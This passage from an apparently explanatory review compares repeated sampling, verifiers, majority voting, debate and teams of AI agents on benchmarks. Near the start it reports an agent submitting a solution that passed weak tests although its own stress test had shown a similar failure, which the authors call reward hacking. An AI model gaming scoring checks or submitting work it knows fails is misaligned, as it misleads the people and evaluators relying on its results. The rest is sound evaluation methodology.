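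The exact limits depend on the tests. Much of the effect came from problems with particularly poor tests, and better tests would allow more attempts. But people wrote these tests, and users often have to rely on tests written by a model, which may be worse.

Even a benchmark's official tests can accept a wrong solution. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task that asked for a fast program to compute a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. One solution passed although it gave wrong results for some two-by-two matrices. The correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size, and the speed test didn't check the answers. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the solution exploited the scoring. It may just have been a bug, since their counterexample included entries of about 10^23 next to entries below 1. But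 the agent submitted the program even though its own stress test had reported a similar failure.

Tests can also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues tested known correct solutions to 122 competitive programming problems, and for 35 of the problems at least one correct solution failed. For pass@k, these errors partly offset the wrong solutions that pass, but an evaluator can't assume the two kinds of error cancel out.

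### Scores from a trained model

When no test can show whether an answer is right, developers can use best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The results can get worse as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include wrong answers that the reward model greatly overrates.

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, the expected shortfall of best-of-n from the best possible answer grows at least as fast as the square root of n times the reward model's average squared error, until it reaches a fixed level. Even a small average error can therefore lead to a large shortfall if n is large enough. In the paper's experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small model, on problems from the AIME mathematics contest, the accuracy of best-of-n tended to fall as the number of attempts rose from 100 to 2,000.

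A scoring model works better when its training resembles the task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Scout, a small verifier trained on annotated failures of AI agents. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 90.2%, compared with 84.3% for the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro choosing from the same attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout scored 78.0%, only 0.6 points more than the best general model. Most of its training examples came from command-line work, so its advantage may not carry over to other kinds of tasks.

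### Majority vote

Majority voting needs no verifier. It picks the most common answer, so it works only when answers can match, as with numbers or multiple-choice options. It is poorly suited to proofs and programs because two correct ones rarely have the same text.

As the number of attempts grows, the share of attempts giving each answer approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote converges on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. With 100 attempts, the correct answer wins the vote only about one time in ten, and with 1,000 attempts it almost never wins, even though pass@k approaches 100%. If the two percentages were swapped, voting would raise the model's accuracy on the question from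 40% to nearly 100%.

Voting makes a model more consistent, which helps when its most common answer is correct, but voting can't select a correct answer that the model rarely gives. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with either voting or reward models levelled off at around 100 attempts, while coverage kept rising.

Di and colleagues propose best-of-majority, a rule that combines majority voting with best-of-n. It discards every answer that makes up less than a chosen share of the attempts, then uses the reward model to choose among the rest. On 500 MATH problems with 500 attempts each, best-of-n scored 83.6%, majority voting 86.4%, and best-of-majority between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the cut-off. They prove that, with a suitable cut-off, the rule does not get worse with more attempts, and that no other rule has a substantially better worst case.

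The cut-off must be lower than the rate at which the model gives the correct answer, and nobody knows that rate in advance. With a cut-off of 0.5%, the rule would nearly always discard a correct answer that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts. Best-of-majority is therefore a better way to choose among fairly common answers, but it doesn't recover the rare successes that raise pass@k when k is large.

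### Models that judge attempts

A general-purpose model can also act as the verifier, including the model that made the attempts. Kwok and colleagues have the verifier rate two attempts from 1 to 20. For each attempt, they average all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the verifier gives to each, instead of taking the single rating it would write. This removes ties, which occurred in 27% of comparisons with single ratings.

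Asking the judge repeatedly helps only a little. In comparisons between a successful and a failed attempt, the judge favoured the successful one 74.7% of the time with one judgement per attempt, and 77.5% of the time when 16 judgements were averaged. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes consistently.

More seriously, judges accept failures that look like successes. *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 203 recorded agent runs, of which about 23% had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 91.5% of the successes but also accepted about four in five of the failures, so only 26% of the runs it accepted were real successes, barely more than the share among all runs.

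Han and colleagues then had each judge choose from up to ten runs per task. With a single run, the success rate was 22.9%. With ten, it was 22.3% when GPT-5.2 chose and 45.5% when an agent chose using inspection instructions refined on earlier mistakes. Some judges did best with five runs and worse with ten. The test covered only 14 tasks, so small differences between judges mean little. The tasks came from a collection in which each had both successful and failed runs, so a perfect selector would have done far better than 45.5%.

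Better verifier design can greatly reduce false acceptances. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three verifiers with human judgements on two sets of web-task runs. The oldest verifier accepted 45% of failures in one set and 60% in the other, while the paper's own verifier accepted 1% and 8%. The new verifier writes separate criteria for the task without seeing the run, then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. But it also rejects nearly a third of real successes.

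That is a good trade for repeated sampling. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of attempts. Using the error rates from the first set and the false-acceptance formula, adjusted for rejected successes, about 16% of the runs accepted by the oldest verifier would be real successes. For the new verifier the figure is 88%, or 49% with its error rates from the second set. Both sets were small, with 140 and 106 runs, and the human labels were uncertain. After seeing the new verifier's reasoning, annotators changed about 17% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

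Judges also do better when they can run checks themselves. In Sun and colleagues' system, several model roles list what the task requires, propose checks, run them and review the results, and an ordinary program turns the findings into a verdict. The role that lists the requirements never sees the attempt, so a faulty attempt can't lower the standard. The researchers tested the system on recorded attempts at 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, with five attempts per task:

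| How the attempt was chosen | Tasks solved, out of 89 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna scores the transcripts | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash scores its own attempts | about 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna runs checks | 80 |
| Perfect selection | 86 |

The 80 may be slightly too high, because a task counted as solved if any of the attempts tied for first place had succeeded. In two of the system's six misses, it approved a failed attempt after relying on evidence that the attempt had left behind. In two others, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only successful attempt. In the last two, it couldn't run the necessary checks.

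### Who checks the work in a real population

Users rarely have the correct answers that evaluators use to grade attempts, and if they did, they would have little need for an agent. For example, *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated environments, compares the changes an agent makes with a reference list of the correct ones. Its verdicts matched the labels on 98% of 450 runs, a higher rate than that of judges that relied on a model alone.

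To estimate how well isolated instances would perform without an answer key, an evaluator could have them submit one answer, chosen using only the checks available in real use, and use the key only to mark it. The result would be their selected accuracy.

A team can narrow the gap by making verification part of the work. Some instances can write tests while others solve the problem, or try to break one another's solutions, or translate a promising argument into Lean. Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, for example, used an arbiter to judge the flaws that agents reported. Isolated instances can do some of this too, but each has to build its own checks, while one good test can serve a whole team. (Whether agents with the same information gain more from discussion than from a vote is a separate question.)

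When copies of a model review each other's answers, they can miss the same errors because they share their weights and therefore many of their blind spots. Suppose each reviewer accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time, and an answer needs approval from three reviewers. One wrong answer in 1,000 would get through if their mistakes were independent, and one in ten if they always made the same mistakes. The real figure for copies is probably somewhere in between. Running code or a proof checker gives the reviewers evidence that doesn't depend on their shared judgement.

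A verifier can also improve the attempts it chooses among. Sun and colleagues let their verifier send objections to an agent while it was still working. With this help, the number of tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved rose from 63 to 73 of 87 on Terminal-Bench and from 37 to 45 of 50 on CyberGym, a test of finding inputs that crash vulnerable software. On one mathematics problem, the agent's first answer was off by only about 10^−15, too little for its numerical checks to detect. The verifier showed by algebra that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it.

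These gains show that feedback can make an attempt succeed when it would otherwise have failed, which no selection rule can do. It's unclear whether checking is the best use of the budget, because the verifier made runs take about ten times as long and Sun and colleagues didn't compare it with giving the unaided agent equivalent resources for more attempts. They also ran each task only once with the verifier and once without.

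### When pass@k is a fair guide

How much pass@k overstates what isolated instances can achieve depends on whether success at the task is obvious and how serious the consequences of a failed attempt are.

| | Failed attempts are cheap | Failed attempts are costly |
|---|---|---|
| **Success is obvious** | Proving a formal theorem, or crashing a program on one's own computer: pass@k is a fair guide | Breaking into a guarded network: pass@k is too high, because a failure may end the operation |
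| **Success is not obvious** | Answering a mathematics question without a key: use selected accuracy | Choosing a medical treatment: use selected accuracy and subtract the harm from wrong choices |

Being able to submit several answers moves a task towards the top left of the table. In Di and colleagues' experiment on MATH, the selection rule changed the score by up to four points when only one answer was allowed. When ten were allowed, every rule scored about 90%, because the ten usually included the correct answer.

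The consequences of failed tries can limit the chance of success, even when a success is easy to recognise. Suppose an intruder succeeds with probability p on each try, and each failure has a probability d of alerting the defenders, who then block all further tries. The chance of ever getting in is p / (p + (1 − p)d), the same formula as for false acceptances with d in place of f. If p is 1% and d is 10%, the intruder gets in about 9% of the time, although pass@100 is 63%. An intruder who can practise on a private copy of the target mostly avoids this limit, because failures there alert nobody.

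## Sampling against discussion when every agent has the same information

Many studies that report a benefit from teamwork compare a team of agents with a single call to the same model. The comparison is unfair because five agents that talk for three rounds make 15 calls. Some or all of the team's advantage may come from the extra tries at the question, which repeated sampling also provides.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates the problem with invented numbers. One call answers 60% of questions correctly. Three agents that answer, read one another's answers and answer again score 70%. A majority vote among three separate samples scores 68%, so eight of the team's ten extra points can be gained without discussion. A vote among eight samples, which uses about as much compute as the team, scores 72%, two points more than the team.

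Researchers mostly study two kinds of discussion. In a *debate*, each agent answers the question, then reads the others' answers and revises its own for a fixed number of rounds, often followed by a vote. In a *mixture-of-agents*, the agents work in layers. Each agent reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes a better one, and a final agent merges the last layer's answers. The usual alternative without communication is a majority vote among independent samples, also called *self-consistency*. In the comparisons below, every agent starts with the same question and evidence, unlike in teams that split a large body of evidence among their members.

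### Counting what a team spends

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's PACE method tracks six resources: thinking tokens (text a model writes for itself before answering), total tokens read and written, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers. No experiment can equalise all six, so researchers have to declare, before they see the results, which ones they will match.

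Differences in tools are easy to overlook when comparing a team of agents with repeated sampling. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), one of the studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, includes a benchmark on which a hand-built team scored 96.5%, compared with 57.0% for a vote among five samples. Teams designed by automatic methods scored between 20.2% and 63.0%. The hand-built team had specialised tools that the voting samples lacked, so its lead is poor evidence that discussion helps.

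Under the PACE rule described earlier, a team gets credit only for beating a baseline that could use at least as much of every matched resource. Beating a baseline that had a lower limit doesn't settle whether the team is better, because the baseline might have done as well with a few more samples.

To apply the rule to tokens, a researcher needs to know how many samples cost as much as a debate. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and the answer makes up a share r of the tokens in one sample, with the prompt making up the rest. The agents make KT calls, each of which costs at least as much as one sample. In every round after the first, each agent also reads K − 1 answers from the others, and each of these adds a fraction r of a sample. The total is

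k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate's ten calls use as many tokens as ten samples. The agents also read 20 messages, each equivalent to half a sample, which brings the total to 20 samples. A vote among five samples, a common baseline, would therefore use a quarter of the debate's tokens.

Longer debates cost much more if agents reread the whole conversation. With five agents, five rounds and the same r, a debate costs as much as 65 samples if agents read only the previous round, and 150 if they reread every earlier message, including their own.

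### Why discussion adds no evidence

If all agents read the same prompt and have no other evidence, nothing they write can add evidence about the answer. Every message depends only on the prompt, earlier messages and the random choices the model makes while writing, and those choices are unrelated to the right answer. Someone who could draw every possible conclusion from the prompt would therefore learn nothing about the answer from the conversation.

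Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that the transcript of the discussion carries no information about the right answer beyond what the shared prompt provides. In the notation of information theory, I(Y; H | X) = 0, where Y is the right answer, H the transcript and X the prompt.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a related argument about teams that pass summaries from one agent to the next. An agent with the full context could write the same summary and then reason from it as the next agent would, so the best possible use of the full context is at least as good as the best possible use of the summary.

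Both arguments are about ideal reasoners, and real models fall well short of that. For real models, messages can save computation even when they add no evidence. If the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, the question already determines the answer, so a message suggesting 83 adds no information in the technical sense. But an agent that reads it can divide 8,051 by 83 and get 97, while an agent working alone might run out of time before trying 83.

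Tran and Kiela acknowledge a similar exception. Models often overlook relevant facts in a long or noisy context, so an agent that reads a good summary may do better than one that reads everything. The information argument also doesn't apply when agents can run code, search the web or test an action, because the results add evidence that wasn't in the prompt.

The argument therefore rules out the pooling of evidence as an explanation for a team's success. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a given amount of computation helps more when used for discussion or for separate attempts.

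### How discussion can weaken a vote

A vote works best when the voters make different mistakes, and discussion tends to make their answers more alike. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) model agents that update their beliefs using one another's answers as evidence. They prove that, in this model, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. Right answers from other agents raise it and wrong ones lower it, and on average these effects cancel out. Any improvement over a single agent then comes mainly from the vote.

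A simpler model by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how a majority vote can become less accurate when agents copy each other. Suppose five agents each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they answer independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. Now suppose that in each round, every agent has some chance of copying another agent picked at random. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but eventually they all agree, so the vote is also right only 60% of the time.

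Real agents don't copy at random, and a good argument may persuade more agents than a bad one. Suppose that in each round 20% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, while 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. The group's accuracy then moves towards 20/(20 + 10), or 67%, wherever it starts. Discussion therefore raises accuracy in a group that starts below 67% and lowers it in one that starts above.

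Outside feedback changes this balance. If a test blocks nine out of ten switches to a wrong answer and allows every switch to the right one, accuracy drifts towards 20/(20 + 1), or 95%. But the same test could help choose among independent samples, so a fair comparison has to use it for both discussion and sampling.

### What the published comparisons found

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies covering 516 team configurations. In 474 comparisons with either a vote-style baseline or a single agent on a matched budget, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and were ahead in 26% of comparisons. Five of the studies compared teams with both a single call and repeated sampling. In these, 123 team results beat a single call, but 53 of those did not beat repeated sampling.

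Under PACE's rule, 356 of the 516 configurations did no better than a baseline that had the same limit or used no more of the measured resource. Another 51 did better than the baseline with the same limit or while using less of that resource. The remaining 109 were undetermined.

These figures don't show how often teams fail in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not search the literature systematically, six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the configurations. Of the 156 comparisons where both sides had the same limit on thinking, steps or samples, 115 showed differences within the estimated noise, 29 clearly favoured the baseline and 12 clearly favoured the team.

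Choi and colleagues tested 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. On average, a single run scored 67.0%, a vote among five samples scored 74.7%, and a two-round debate among five agents scored 71.5%. The comparison is particularly clean because the vote used the answers that the debaters gave before reading one another's messages. The debate started from the same answers and used more computation, but scored about three points lower than the vote.

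One case accounts for much of that average. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 99% on arithmetic questions by voting and 76% after debate. Debate was ahead in six of the 14 pairings, tied in one and behind in seven, and the median difference was less than one point. The results are good evidence that voting explains most of debate's apparent benefit, but weaker evidence that debate usually does harm.

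Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now outdated model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Five agents debated over three rounds. In one version, the agents received messages about unrelated questions instead of their peers' answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 40.8% | 1,172 |
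| Vote among 16 samples | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 50.8% | 13,409 |
| Debate | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Debate with messages about other questions | 55.0% | 19,144 |

Debate scored about 1.5 points lower than voting, a difference within the noise, since the 95% interval runs from 6.5 points worse to 3.5 points better. Debate also used about 40% more tokens. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave voting enough extra samples to match debate's total token use, debate's estimated deficit grew to 2.6 points, still within the noise. Mixture-of-agents was clearly worse than voting, by about seven points.

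Debate was nearly as accurate with the unrelated messages as with real ones, so most of its 16-point lead over a single call can't have come from what the agents told one another. All five debaters also ended up with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples, so someone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted the debate too much.

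### When the alternative is one longer run

Tran and Kiela compared teams of agents to a single agent that could use the whole thinking budget in one call. They tested four models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that require combining several facts. With a budget of 100 thinking tokens, debate scored 37.0% on average and the single agent 29.0%, but 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent scored 39.0% and debate 38.0%.

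Larger budgets favoured the single agent a little more. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated that debate and a team that worked in sequence trailed the single agent by an average of 2.3 to 3.5 points at budgets from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. With the Gemini models, a single call often showed much less thinking than its budget allowed, while teams showed more. If the visible text reflects the computation used, this gave the teams an advantage.

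These results support using one long run in place of a discussion, but they don't support splitting the same budget among many samples. Tran and Kiela also tested a group of independent workers with a judge that picked the best answer. With a budget of 500 tokens, this group averaged 31.0%, the lowest score of any design, perhaps because each worker had only part of a small budget. An evaluator who uses sampling as a stand-in for a team has to give each attempt enough tokens to finish the task.

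In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested a team of agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that take many steps, such as finding an object and moving it, and are carried out through text commands. The team had a planner, an executor that chose the actions, and a critic that stepped in when progress stalled, all using the same model with 7 billion parameters. Dylan and colleagues automatically improved the prompts of the team and of a single executor, allowing each the same total number of model calls to search for better prompts.

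The team completed 76.9% of 134 new tasks, and the single agent completed 75.4%. The two had equal budgets only during the search, and in this final test the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The searches left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and these two roles had little influence on the executor's actions even though they kept making calls.

This null result is imprecise. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent solved seven that the team failed, which is compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about four points against the team to seven in its favour. When Dylan and colleagues instead gave both sides the same number of task runs during the search, which let the team make more calls, both scored 73.9%. The team had a lower average score on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, but that difference could be due to chance. Planning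 and criticism may not help when a small model has to do both, and a stronger model could use the same roles better.

Separate attempts can also beat a single agent that keeps revising its work. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, gave models 216 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, with a limit of $2 or 50 model calls per problem. One method drew separate complete solutions, another let one agent write, run and debug code in a terminal, and a third divided the money among three such agents working separately. The contest's judge decided whether any submission was correct.

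Sampling separate solutions solved more problems than either agent method, both at every level of spending and for the same number of calls. The agents often kept adjusting a poor algorithm when the problem needed a different one. Their costs also rose faster than the number of calls, because each call processed a longer history.

Dong and Shigida derive a rule for choosing between methods when someone can retry a problem until the judge accepts a solution. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, the best method for a large budget is the one with the highest value of

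−ln(1 − p) / c

For example, suppose a quick attempt succeeds 10% of the time and costs $0.05, while a long one succeeds 50% of the time and costs $1. Dividing −ln(1 − success rate) by cost gives about 2.1 for the quick attempt and 0.7 for the long one. If attempts are independent, spending $2 on 40 quick attempts gives a 98.5% chance of at least one success, compared with 75% for two long attempts.

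The rule requires a reliable judge and independent attempts. It also applies to one task at a time, because a quick method that works well on one problem may have almost no chance on another. Dong and Shigida tested only one agent program and no communicating teams, so their study shows the value of fresh starts but not of conversation. Contest problems suit fresh starts because the whole problem fits in one prompt, but to repair a large program, an agent has to explore the code before it can propose a fix.

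### Why one study found a benefit from discussion

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found that two kinds of discussion, debate and mixture-of-agents, both beat voting when they used similar amounts of compute. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. A single run scored 64.3%, the best vote 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%.

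Part of the disagreement with other studies may come from how the studies measure computation. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated computing time instead of counting tokens, and models read text much faster than they write it. By their formulas, with their hardware and the 70B model, reading a token takes about 8% as long as writing one. The five-agent, two-round debate that uses as many tokens as 20 samples would take as much computing time as 11 or 12. Neither measure is wrong, but methods in which agents read a lot compare better when measured by time.

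Taking more votes would probably not have closed the gap, though, because the accuracy of voting stopped improving at around ten samples. Voting can only return the model's most common answer, while an agent that reads several solutions can pick a less common one with better reasoning or combine the sound parts of two. Reading different solutions seems to matter, because agents that repeatedly criticised and revised only their own answer did worse than a single run.

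Chance could also account for part of the gap. Each score has a margin of error of about three points. All methods answered the same questions, so the differences between them are more certain than the separate scores, but Wunderlich and colleagues don't report margins for those differences. They also chose each method's best result after trying many combinations of agents and rounds or layers. Voting had fewer settings to vary, so it had fewer chances to get a lucky score.

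Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated this kind of selection with 20 team designs that were no better than the baseline. Judging the winner without accounting for how it was picked led to a false finding of improvement in 24.6% of trials, compared with 2.0% when the design was picked on one set of questions and tested on another. However, Wunderlich and colleagues found a similar pattern on a second benchmark and with a smaller model, so luck is less likely to be the full explanation.

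Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also used the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found mixture-of-agents clearly worse than voting, so model size doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. The disagreement might come from the arrangement of agents and layers, since Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested only one arrangement, or from the prompts or the way each study extracted final answers. It is reasonable to conclude that mixture-of-agents can beat voting by a few points when it is well tuned, but not that it will do so in a new setting.

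Sampling and discussion are also hard to separate here. Under PACE's definitions, drawing several samples and having a model read them all before choosing one counts as communication. By that standard, some of the model-based verifiers used to select among attempts are very simple teams. If mixture-of-agents beats a vote, the gain may come from having one model that reads the samples well at the end. Some support for this comes from the two-layer designs that Wunderlich and colleagues tested, in which one model reads a set of independent samples and writes the final answer. With only three samples to read, such a design scored 70.1%, compared with 68.7% for the best vote and 71.4% for the best four-layer design, although differences this small could be due to chance.

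### How far sampling can replace discussion

When every agent can attempt a short question from the same prompt, a vote among enough samples usually gives a fair estimate of how well a debate would do. In most well-matched comparisons, the two methods score within a few points of each other, and an evaluator can run the vote without designing a team. The vote should use at least as many samples as the formula for k requires. A model that reads all the samples would be a useful second baseline.

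Pass@k is at least as high as the score from a vote over the same samples, because a vote can't choose a right answer that no sample gave. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, voting scored 74.7%, so pass@5 must have been at least that high. Debate averaged 71.5%, so an evaluator who had treated pass@5 as an upper limit on debate's average score would have been correct. In Wunderlich and colleagues' study, mixture-of-agents did beat voting, but nothing in the study suggests that it also beat pass@k with the same number of samples.

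But an average score can't rule out that discussion sometimes solves a question that all the samples missed. A team could get ten easy questions wrong through false agreement and one hard question right through a useful hint, and its average would still fall. For an argument that the model can't do something, that one hard question could matter most. To look for such cases, researchers would have to compare results question by question and check whether the team solves more new questions than the same number of additional samples would.

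Most of the evidence also comes from models well behind the current best, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5. These models predate the teamwork training that Moonshot and OpenAI described in 2026. An agent with that training may be better at recognising a useful message and less likely to give up a correct answer because the others disagree.

Task length is a more serious limitation. On a multiple-choice question, agents have little to share except an answer and the reasons for it, which each agent can produce alone in a few minutes. On a task that takes hours, an agent may find a working piece of code or discover that an approach fails, and every other agent can then use that result without repeating the work, which isn't possible if the agents only vote on final answers.

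## What agents gain by building on one another's partial results

Isolated attempts can't build on one another's partial successes. A group of agents that saves what worked and continues from there can solve tasks that few single attempts would solve.

A made-up task shows how large the difference can be. It has five stages, and each try at a stage succeeds with probability 0.1. A full attempt must pass all five in a row, which happens on average once in 100,000 attempts, so 100 independent attempts have about a 0.1% chance of at least one success.

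If 100 agents make one try each, 20 at every stage, and save each success for the others, at least one try at a given stage succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 87.8%. The group then passes all five stages with probability 0.878^5, or 52%. Isolated agents would need about 74,000 full attempts to do as well. If the group instead sent every try to the first unsolved stage, it would need at least five successes in 100 tries, which happens 97.6% of the time.

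Extra work doesn't explain the gain. An isolated attempt that stops at its first failure involves about 1.1 tries on average, so 100 of them involve about 111 tries.

The example assumes that agents can recognise when a stage has succeeded and that others can continue from the saved result. Even a check that accepts only 5% of failed tries may not be enough, because only 69% of the accepted results at each stage are actual successes, and the chance that all five are is 16%. If the agents can't tell before the end whether a stage has worked, the task in effect has one stage, and sharing can't help.

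A single agent that saves its work and makes 100 tries in a row also has a 97.6% chance of success. A team would finish sooner, but its chance would be higher only if it added something else, such as a fresh approach when one agent gets stuck.

### Sharing each step forward

Real agents usually keep their own progress during a run, so isolated agents are better off than the example suggests. Park and colleagues use a simple model to compare isolated agents with a team that shares progress. The isolated group finishes when its fastest member has completed every stage. The team moves on as soon as anyone completes a stage, so a different agent can be the first to finish each one. The team's total time is the sum of the shortest times for each stage, which can never exceed the fastest single agent's total time.

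For example, suppose five agents have two hours to finish a task with five stages. Each stage takes one agent an hour on average, and a breakthrough is equally likely at every moment. A single agent finishes in time about 5% of the time, at least one of five isolated agents does so 24% of the time, and a team that shares progress does so 97% of the time. The team's chance drops to 37% if its members duplicate one another so closely that the five do the work of two.

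Park and colleagues use the same model to explain why communication didn't help pairs of agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. One task is to set up a mailing list, and its public test checks whether people can subscribe but not whether announcements reach them. Without a reliable check on progress, a task like this behaves as if it had only one stage, however many steps it takes.

In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, finishing a level is a checkpoint that every agent can recognise. Averaged over 25 games, teams of five completed the whole game in 8.0% of trials, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. The teams' lead grew towards the end of the games, as the model would predict. They were 1.2 times as likely as the independent agents to get within five levels of the end, and 3.6 times as likely to finish.

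Park and colleagues estimate that it takes 33 independent agents to match a team of five, but only on average across games. On the game that teams of five usually completed and solo agents never did, the estimated completion rate for 33 independent agents is still zero. They make up the difference on two other games, each of which a solo agent completed once in 64 runs. A group of 33 drawn from those runs would include the successful one about half the time, while teams of five completed those games in 15% and 20% of trials.

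In SB26, one of the two games that solo agents had completed once, 15% of teams passed the final level, while a lone agent with five times the usual number of moves never did. But when five teammates had to divide one agent's normal allowance, they did worse than a single agent, which suggests that each member needs enough resources to discover something worth sharing.

### How a failed idea can help a teammate

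Park and colleagues also had agents pack irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 three hours per run and compared 60 solo runs with 20 teams of three, so both sides had the same number of agent-hours. The best team filled 94.5% of the rectangle on average, compared with 88.3% for the best solo run. The previous record was 89.4%.

The winning team's log records how its agents built on one another's work. The first agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied cells, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the description and wrote its own version, which was fast enough to try every orientation of each piece and raised the score above 90%. A third agent then also rewarded contact with the rectangle's walls. If the agents had worked independently, the first agent's idea would have produced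 only another mediocre result.

Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents also benefited from combining their work when they spent 96 hours trying to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. The team's best program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four agents working independently and 2,461 for the best known human solution. Late in the run, one agent had a 1,993-byte version, which was larger than the team's best of 1,970. Combining it with a teammate's design produced a program smaller than either.

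These are single successful runs, so they show what a team can do but not how often it succeeds. Understanding AI described the study as a sign that teams may add capabilities rather than just speed up existing ones, but cautioned that the result may not extend beyond a few examples.

### One hundred agents or ten teams of ten

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B agents on 12 long tasks with numerical scores. Each agent worked for 12 hours, or six on the browser task. The researchers used flat teams of ten agents, with a shared forum and no manager. Each agent had its own workspace and decided when to read or post. A team's score was the best result of any member.

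The table compares the best of 100 independent agents with the best of ten such teams. Higher scores are better on every task.

| Task | 100 independent agents | Ten teams of ten | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carleson Formalization (completing a formal proof) | 19.0 | 54.8 | +187.7% |
| KDA Chunk Forward (speeding up a GPU program) | 11.83 | 16.54 | +39.8% |
| SwinMLP BF16 (speeding up a vision network) | 6.29 | 8.33 | +32.5% |
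| Borden Source Inversion (locating groundwater pollution) | 89.3 | 109.0 | +22.1% |
| Graph Node Classification (machine learning) | 81.5 | 95.1 | +17.0% |
| Browser Exploit (attacking a browser flaw) | 6.00 | 7.00 | +16.7% |
| MoE Load Balance (spreading work across GPUs) | 0.750 | 0.820 | +9.2% |
| Dabic Gravity Inversion (geophysics) | 33.1 | 34.6 | +4.6% |
| Multiscale Cantilever (structural design) | 11.50 | 11.70 | +1.7% |
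| Ad Placement Optimization (arranging rectangles) | 77.3 | 77.8 | +0.7% |
| Active Learning (choosing which data to label) | 0.560 | 0.550 | −1.6% |
| Kimi-Linear Decode (speeding up text generation) | 2.36 | 2.16 | −7.9% |

Teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. Without the Carleson Formalization task, the average gain falls to about 12%. Wang and colleagues had only 10 or 11 team runs per task, so each best-of-ten team score is based on little more than one observation, and the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

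The largest gains don't depend on one lucky team. On KDA Chunk Forward, eight of the ten teams beat the best of 100 independent agents. On Carleson Formalization, teams averaged 23.2, which was higher than the best independent agent's score.

The budgets match in agent-hours but not in tokens, because team members used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as independent agents. Extra independent agents probably wouldn't have closed the largest gaps. On KDA Chunk Forward, going from 50 to 100 agents raised the expected best score only from 11.77 to 11.83.

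Wang and colleagues compared ten teams of ten agents with a single team of 100 on four tasks. They ran few teams of 100, but the ten smaller teams did better on all four tasks, by between 8% and 30%.

### Why several small teams can beat both extremes

To explain these results, Wang and colleagues treat a team as a single sample that uses more resources than an agent. Suppose sample scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of N samples should score near the level that one sample in N exceeds. The share of a normal distribution more than u standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−u²/2), and setting this equal to 1/N gives u ≈ √(2 ln N).

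If each sample costs c agents, a budget of B agents buys N = B/c samples, so

expected best ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln(B/c))

The expected best score is a team's mean score plus the gain from picking the best of several teams' results. The mean counts in full at every budget, while using more of the budget per team only reduces the gain from selection, which grows slowly with the budget. Independent agents each use one unit of the budget, so they gain the most from selection but start from a low mean. A single team of all the agents uses the whole budget, B, so it has only one result and its expected score is just its mean. Several small teams can have a high mean and still gain from selection.

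More generally, a method with mean μ₂, standard deviation σ₂ and cost c beats independent agents with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ when

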